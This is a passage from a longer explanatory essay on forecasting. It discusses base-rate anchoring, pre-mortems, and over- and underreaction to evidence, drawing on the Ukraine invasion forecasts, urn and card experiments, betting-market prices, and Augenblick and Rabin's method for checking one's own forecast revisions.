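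Forecasts of an event that eventually happens have to end up high, so a rising series looks like slow learning even when every step was correct. The rise in the Metaculus forecasts therefore doesn't show that the crowd gave up the old rate too slowly. If Russia had withdrawn its troops in February, January's 52% would look like an overreaction. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) gives the community a baseline score of −6.1 for the question, where always answering 50% scores zero. That is a poor result, but the score on one question can't show what the right forecast was in December.

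Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster recognized by the Good Judgment Project, told 80,000 Hours (2022) that his answer in January had been, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." Good forecasters he knew had argued the same way. He called this mirror imaging, or assuming that the people you are forecasting see things as you do. He hadn't started from a historical rate, and said he wished he had looked at databases of past wars to get one. His forecast was too low because he misjudged an incentive, which is the same mistake the Opus agent made on the Brazilian bill.

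Clay Graubard, who ran a forecasting website, started from base rates and moved towards the particulars as he learned more. Two months after the invasion, he recalled putting the chance of it at 62% on 1 January, lowering it during the January talks, and raising it to 88% by the start of February and about 99% by 20 or 21 February. He attributed his success to a theory of what each side wanted and what it would give up to get it. He used the theory to decide which developments to watch, such as whether Ukraine would accept the Minsk II agreement, which would have given the separatist regions an effective veto over Ukraine joining NATO.

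Troop movements alone were ambiguous, because a bluff has to look like a real threat. The likelihood ratio of a build-up therefore depends on how often bluffing leaders would go that far. De Neufville changed his mind when Russia began doing things a bluff hardly needed, such as moving blood supplies and changing the rules for conscripts.

By about 18 February there were dozens of such signals. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*, a post explaining the Metaculus forecast, lists Russian units moving into attack positions, the US embassy leaving Kyiv and at least 34 countries telling their citizens to leave. These signals weren't independent, since many of the governments were probably acting on the same American intelligence. The median forecast was then 79%, while a version weighted toward forecasters with good track records was at 65%. The lower forecast turned out to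 be worse, but a single event is no reason to distrust track records.

### Imagining the failure in advance

One common remedy for holding to a base rate too long is the pre-mortem, in which forecasters imagine that their forecast was wrong and write down the most likely reason. Someone who has given a stalled bill a 30% chance of passing imagines that it is January and the bill has passed. They then explain why the leaders acted, a question missing from the Opus agent's reasoning about Brazil.

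The agent study offers suggestive evidence for it. Anticipating failures or reviewing past ones was among the top three themes in 37.8% of the stronger system's rationales and 9.5% of the Opus agent's. Considering other perspectives was among the top three in 20.3% and 5.1%, respectively. These were among the largest differences between the two, but Liptay and colleagues accept that the stronger system's fixed structure probably influenced the rankings. A system can include a section on what might go wrong without that section improving its forecasts.

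Telling an agent to reason well doesn't reliably help either. A longer prompt with advice on good forecasting left the Opus agent's score at 0.131 on the full set of questions. The same prompt improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.129 when it worked from research summaries prepared for it. The advice was general, so this is only indirect evidence about pre-mortems.

The evidence from human forecasters has a similar gap. Pre-mortems and considering other perspectives were only two of the ten principles in the Good Judgment Project's training course, so the randomized trial of the course can't show what either contributed.

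A pre-mortem can also cause the retreat to a safer number that the reviewers criticized. Anyone can think of a reason why a forecast might fail, and a forecaster who moves towards the middle after each one will end up too cautious. The forecaster should instead check each reason, for instance against the government's calendar, and change the forecast only if the check turns something up. It also helps to imagine failure in both directions, so a forecaster at 70% should explain how the bill could have passed easily as well as how it could have died.

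Near certainty, a little extra caution barely worsens a forecaster's score. De Neufville said that Graubard's 99% forecast made him think of all the possibilities nobody had considered. Graubard wondered whether going from 96% to 99% had been worth 40 hours of work. When Russia invaded, the Brier score for a 99% forecast was only 0.0015 better than for a 96% forecast. Lowering a sound 70% forecast to 50% worsens the expected score by 0.04, more than 25 times as much.

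Seeking other perspectives has somewhat better support, at least when it means combining several people's forecasts. In the agent study, the average of four agents' forecasts scored better than any one agent's. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that working in teams somewhat improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, where the organizers advised team members to seek out different views.

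The project's best forecasts came from small teams of superforecasters, after an adjustment called extremizing, which pushes an average away from 50%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the evidence, so their average is more cautious than a forecast based on all of it. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%. So if everyone in the group has overlooked the same summit and stayed near a low base rate, extremizing pushes their forecast even lower and makes the error worse.

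Other perspectives therefore help most when they come from people who know different things. Graubard recommended collecting sources that disagree with each other. Astral Codex Ten's review of pundits on Ukraine has an example. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, and concluded that Putin wouldn't try because he "is not a fool". Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, correctly expected Putin to invade but thought Ukrainian resistance would collapse within a week. A forecaster who had used Karlin to judge what Putin wanted and Luttwak to judge how the fighting would go would have done better than either.

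## Predicting which error a case invites

The same people overreact to some news and underreact to other news, sometimes within a single experiment. In 1992 Griffin and Tversky proposed that this happens because people respond mostly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, rather than its weight, meaning how reliable it is.

Suppose a coin lands either heads 70% of the time or tails 70% of the time. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence that it favours heads than getting four in five, even though four in five looks more convincing because 80% is more lopsided than 53%. Each tail cancels one head, which leaves four extra heads after the 60 flips and three after the five. Starting from even odds, the chance that the coin favours heads is 97% after the 60 flips and 93% after the five.

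This helps reconcile two sets of experiments that seemed to conflict. The experiments that found conservatism mostly used large samples, whose weight people underrated, while those that found people jumping to conclusions mostly used small samples that looked striking.

### Detecting a switch between urns

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, applied the idea to a task closer to a forecaster's, which was to decide whether a process has changed. A computer began by drawing balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. People saw the balls and had to judge whether the switch had happened.

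A blue ball is better evidence of a switch if switches are common and if the two urns are very different. If the first ball is blue, then:

odds that the computer has switched = q/(1 − q) × d

where q is the chance of a switch before the draw and d is the likelihood ratio of a blue ball. If the urns are 60% red and 60% blue, d is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If they are 90% red and 90% blue, d is 9. Massey and Wu used four switching rates and three pairs of urns. The correct answers after one blue ball are:

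| Chance of a switch before each draw | 60/40 urns | 75/25 urns | 90/10 urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 16% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |

A switch becomes more likely than not after seven blue balls in a row when the switching rate is 2% and the urns are 60/40, but after just one when the rate is 20% and the urns are 90/10.

Someone who paid attention only to the ball would give the same answer in all twelve settings, which would be too high near the top left of the table and too low near the bottom right. Massey and Wu predicted a milder error, which they call system neglect, where people notice the switching rate and the urns but don't allow for them enough.

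In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago gave a probability after every ball and earned more for accurate answers. The switching rate and the urns' contents stayed on the screen throughout. A blue ball typically raised their estimates by 8 percentage points when it should have raised them by 16. They underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings, so this experiment shows at most that they underreacted less in stable settings where the balls were unreliable evidence.

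Even that depends on how one measures the shortfall. In the unstable setting, with a 20% rate and 90/10 urns, people moved 11.6 points when they should have moved 23.1. In the stable setting, with a 2% rate and 60/40 urns, they moved 2.2 points when they should have moved 5.6. The shortfall in points was larger in the unstable setting, as predicted. But people made 50% of the correct change in the unstable setting and only 39% in the stable one, the opposite of the prediction.

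The second experiment avoids this problem by giving people different settings with the same correct answer. With 60/40 urns and a 5% switching rate, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch. With 80/20 urns and a 15% rate, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost the same chance. Participants tended to overestimate the chance when the setting was stable and the balls unreliable, and to underestimate it when the setting was unstable and the balls reliable. Of the 32 participants, 29 mostly followed the predicted pattern.

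In the third experiment, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue as soon as the chance that the ball would come from the blue urn passed 50%. On average, they started when that chance was 11% in the most stable setting with the least reliable balls, and 90% in the least stable setting with the most reliable balls.

People in this experiment also changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, so they overreacted overall, whereas people in the first experiment underreacted. Massey and Wu suggest that someone giving a probability can raise it slightly from the last number, while someone choosing between two colours can change their answer only by switching completely. A forecaster who has to act on a forecast may therefore make a different mistake from one who only has to state it.

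A model fitted to the answers in the first experiment gives a rough idea of how insensitive people were. They treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as if it were about 2, and one of 9 as if it were about 5.5. They treated a switching rate of 2% as about 3% and one of 20% as about 10%. The neglect was worst early in the session but never went away.

People also hardly responded to red balls, which are evidence that nothing has changed. A red ball should typically have lowered their estimates by about 3 points, but the estimates stayed where they were.

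### Weak news and strong news

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that most laboratory studies found underreaction because they used strong evidence. In their own experiment, they showed 500 people one card from one of two decks and asked which deck it had come from, using likelihood ratios from about 1.02 to 20. The earlier experiments they reviewed that used a single signal of this kind never had a likelihood ratio below 1.5.

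People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. The crossover came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The researchers summarize the average response with a formula, in which both logarithms are natural ones:

log of the ratio people act on = 0.88 × (log of the true ratio)^0.76

The table applies this formula to a forecaster who starts at 30% and gives that starting point its full weight.

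| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct forecast | Forecast people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 46% | 45% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 68% | 60% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 81% | 69% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 90% | 76% |

Overreacting to one weak piece of news moves a forecast only about one percentage point too far, while underreacting to a strong one leaves it 12 or more points short. But weak news is far more common. Ten independent items, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should together move a forecast from 30% to 53%. Someone who overreacted to each by the amount the formula predicts would end up at 65%.

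That build-up is more likely when news arrives piece by piece. The researchers found, as Griffin and Tversky had, that people reacted less to several cards shown together than to one card of the same total strength. A forecaster who reads ten hopeful articles over ten days may therefore overreact, while one who sees the same evidence in a single summary may underreact.

Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way news should move their estimates but are unsure how far, so they adjust by a middling amount. Consistent with this, the pattern was stronger among people who answered less consistently, had less practice or scored worse on a short reasoning test. The explanation applies only when the direction is clear. If people can't tell whether a minister's resignation helps or hurts a bill, the theory predicts they will react too little.

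To test the idea without cards, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning after each of several shots. They compared the answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. A basket matters little in the first quarter, when most of the game remains, but a great deal in the fourth. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it.

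### Live betting and economists' forecasts

Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment of a real game, so researchers can't compare prices with it directly. They can instead apply the earlier check on revisions to any part of a game. Over that part, the squared changes in a rational probability p should add up, on average, to the fall in p(1 − p).

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, applied this test to prices on the betting exchange Betfair. After removing very rapid price changes, they found that movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal on average. Augenblick and colleagues then split Betfair prices from about 260,000 games by how much of the game remained, and found opposite errors that the overall average had hidden. In all five sports they studied, prices moved too much early on and too little later, with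 some exceptions near the end of hockey games.

The early error was small. In a typical sport, the excess movement in each twenty-fourth of a game was about equal to a price rising three percentage points and falling back. The researchers found a similar pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The probabilities that option prices implied for where the index would finish moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired.

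Time remaining is only a stand-in for the strength of the news, and prices can move too much for other reasons, including base-rate neglect. The market evidence is therefore less conclusive than the card experiments, but it shows that the pattern also occurs outside small-stakes puzzles.

The evidence from economic forecasts is more mixed. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, cite a review which found that professional forecasters, managers, consumers and investors generally overreact to news, but they note exceptions for inflation and short-term interest rates. Augenblick and colleagues cite other research which finds that overreaction is smaller for series in which changes tend to last, and that people often underreact when changes last longest.

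Their theory could explain this. A rise in interest rates is strong evidence about next year's rates if it will probably persist, while a jump in some other series is weak evidence about next year's values if it will probably fade. A forecaster who responded moderately to both would underreact to the lasting change and overreact to the temporary one. The researchers say this connection is possible but still needs to be worked out.

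### Questions with more than two possible answers

Ba and colleagues describe an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance. After a rise, the chance that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five types are equally likely, a rise should increase the chance that the asset is the best type only from 20% to 28%, because the intermediate types often rise too.

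The researchers tested this with bags of coloured balls. People generally underreacted when there were two possible bags, but with three, most overreacted however informative the balls were. The overreaction kept growing as the number of bags rose to eleven. Ba and colleagues think this happens because people can't attend to every possibility at once, so they concentrate on the one that fits the news best and give it too much probability.

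They also found that the starting probabilities mattered. Even with two bags, people overreacted to surprising balls and underreacted to expected ones. This is relevant to catalysts, which usually matter most when the base rate is low and the news is therefore surprising. However, base-rate neglect predicts the same pattern, because it pulls forecasts towards 50% after any news. This result alone therefore doesn't show that attention is the cause.

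### Judging what has changed and forecasting what will happen

The error people make can depend on the question they are asked, even when the evidence is identical. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 people about firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by an average of 100 a month and a bad firm's by zero, both with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, people estimated the probability that the firm was good. In a separate part of the experiment, they saw the same figure and forecast the next month's growth.

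The correct number is the same for both questions. If a firm has a 60% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0, or 60. But people's answers differed widely:

| | Underreacted | Overreacted | Average change in the answer | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm is good | 61% | 24% | 14.3 | 23.3 |
| Next month's growth | 40% | 54% | 32.7 | 23.3 |

The researchers traced much of the gap to shortcuts. Suppose a firm starts with an even chance of being good, then grows by 90 in a month under the largest random variation the experiment used. The chance that it is good is now about 60%, so the growth forecast should be about 60. In the growth task, 20% of answers were 100 after good news or zero after bad news, as if the firm's type were now certain. Another 12% repeated the figure people had just seen. When people judged the firm's type, the most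 common shortcut was to leave the probability unchanged, as 30% of answers did.

The gap between growth forecasts and judgments about the firm is better established than the overreaction. After the researchers removed answers that were impossible or went in the wrong direction, people no longer overreacted on average when forecasting growth, but their forecasts still moved more than their judgments about the firm. In a version where the price could only go up or down, people underreacted on average in both tasks, and the gap was only marginally significant.

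Reminding people of their own judgment about the firm hardly helped, even though they could do the necessary arithmetic when the researchers asked for it separately. They apparently didn't see the growth forecast as something to calculate from that judgment.

### Where the explanations conflict

These studies agree that people don't allow enough for how reliable news is, but their explanations differ and sometimes predict different errors. In Fan, Liang and Peng's main experiment, people judged the firm and forecast its growth from the same evidence, so the strength of the evidence can't explain why they underreacted in one task and overreacted in the other. Likewise, in the experiments with three or more bags, most people overreacted even to the most informative balls, where a theory based only on the strength of the evidence would predict underreaction.

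Augenblick and colleagues regard the work on attention as complementary to theirs, and the two theories agree about simple questions with two possible answers. Ba and colleagues argue that with three possible answers, uncertainty about how to process the news explains little unless the explanation also includes attention. Real markets have many possible outcomes and still underreact near the end, so more possibilities don't always produce overreaction.

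The results with more bags also complicate the earlier advice to correct for overreaction by listing the separate ways an event might not happen. In these experiments, more possibilities led to more overreaction. Writing down how likely the news would be under each possibility is one way to keep track of the list and still benefit from it.

### Warnings for a stalled bill

None of these experiments involved a legislature or a strike, so applying their results to either is an inference. The switching rate corresponds to how often similar processes change, and the reliability of a ball corresponds to how differently the news would look if the process had changed. A forecaster has to estimate both, whereas participants in the urn experiments saw them on the screen.

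Overreaction seems most likely when a process has been stable for years and the news is ambiguous, as when a minister praises a bill that has stalled under four governments. If leaders in that position change their minds in 2% of months, and ministers are 1.5 times as likely to offer such praise when leaders have changed their minds, the praise raises the chance of a change this month to only about 3%. The forecaster should focus on how often such processes change and how often ministers praise bills that go nowhere.

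Underreaction seems most likely when the process can change easily and the news is hard to explain without such a change. Suppose a single leader controls the agenda, often reverses course, and has just called a special sitting for the bill. This case may resemble the 69% cell of the urn table, where one observation should outweigh a long record. A forecaster who concludes that the sitting is strong evidence should calculate the new probability and adopt it, because an intuitive estimate will probably be too low.

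The Nigerian union leader's threat fits the first description fairly well, since he had reasons to make it whether or not a strike was coming. The 218th signature on the Epstein petition fits the second, at least for predicting whether the House would vote. COP30 is harder to place because the Chamber's leaders could move the bill up the agenda whenever they chose, but the summit was going to happen regardless. Cases are also easy to sort this way once their outcomes are known. The forecasts of the strike and the Brazilian bill came from language models, which may not share people's biases.

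The likely error also depends on how much time remains. Months before a deadline, each day's news about a negotiation usually deserves a smaller response than it seems to, but in the last days a concrete step such as a signed text may deserve a larger one. The red-ball results suggest that forecasters will also be slow to lower a forecast as quiet weeks pass, although a quiet week is evidence only if something could have happened during it.

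The gap between judging a firm and forecasting its growth suggests that forecasters should separate questions about the present state of a process, such as "Has the leadership decided to pass this bill?", from questions about its outcome, such as "Will the bill pass by December?" A forecaster who answers the second question directly may jump from a hopeful sign to near certainty. It is safer to estimate the chance that the process has changed, then calculate the forecast using the weighted average described earlier. The forecaster should check that estimate against the evidence separately, because the calculation won't correct it if it is too cautious.

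### Checking your own record

Forecasters can run the same test on their own past forecasts, one revision at a time. For a revision from p to a new probability r, Augenblick and Rabin compare two quantities:

- movement, which is (r − p)²
- the fall in uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)

Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement leaves (2p − 1)(p − r). If the forecaster is rational, r equals p on average, so this difference averages zero. Someone who moves too much will usually have a positive total, because their forecasts keep returning towards 50% after moving away from it.

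Suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, jumps to 60% when a summit is announced, falls back to 30%, and ends at 0% when the bill fails. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. The uncertainty falls from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero. The forecast moved more than twice as much as it should on average.

A rational forecast can move more than its uncertainty falls on a single question, so such movement doesn't prove overreaction. For example, the chance that two fair coins both land heads starts at 25%, rises to 50% if the first lands heads, and drops to zero if the second lands tails. The movement on that path is 0.31 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.19, although each forecast was the correct probability. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast goes to zero with a movement of only 0.06. Averaged over all four possible results, movement equals the fall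 in uncertainty.

A single forecast's path is strong evidence of a problem only if it is extreme. For a forecast that starts at 50%, one of Augenblick and Rabin's cutoffs for rejecting rational updating with 95% confidence is a movement of 2.69, or about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. They think the true cutoff is probably about half that. No single path can show that someone moved too little, because a rational forecaster may also move very little.

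The test therefore needs many questions. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the usual statistical test of an average only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 19 questions that start at 20%. Detecting a moderate bias takes more. If results varied as much as they do in the coin example, a forecaster who moved 20% too much would need about 45 questions to distinguish the excess from luck.

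A bias of that size is realistic. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved unusually far on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so a person's record should help predict how far their future forecasts will move.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains that random errors in stated probabilities can also produce excess movement, making a rational forecaster appear to overreact. If someone's stated forecasts typically miss their real belief by 5 percentage points in a random direction, each revision adds about 0.005 to the movement. Over 20 revisions, that adds about 0.10, which is large for a question that began with an uncertainty of 0.16.

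Base-rate anchoring can also look like overreaction in this test, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a forecaster gives ten stalled bills a 30% chance each, never revises, and sees five of them pass. The final jump to 100% or 0% counts as movement, which averages 0.29, while the uncertainty falls by only 0.21. The forecaster's mistake was starting too low and staying there, but the result looks the same as moving too much. Augenblick and Rabin's link between overreaction and excess movement assumes that the first forecast was right.

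It therefore makes sense to check first whether events initially given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. If they did, excess movement is much better evidence of overreaction to later news. The forecaster can then run the test separately on revisions from months before the deadline and from the last two weeks, because too much movement early and too little late can cancel out in the overall record, as they did in Betfair's.
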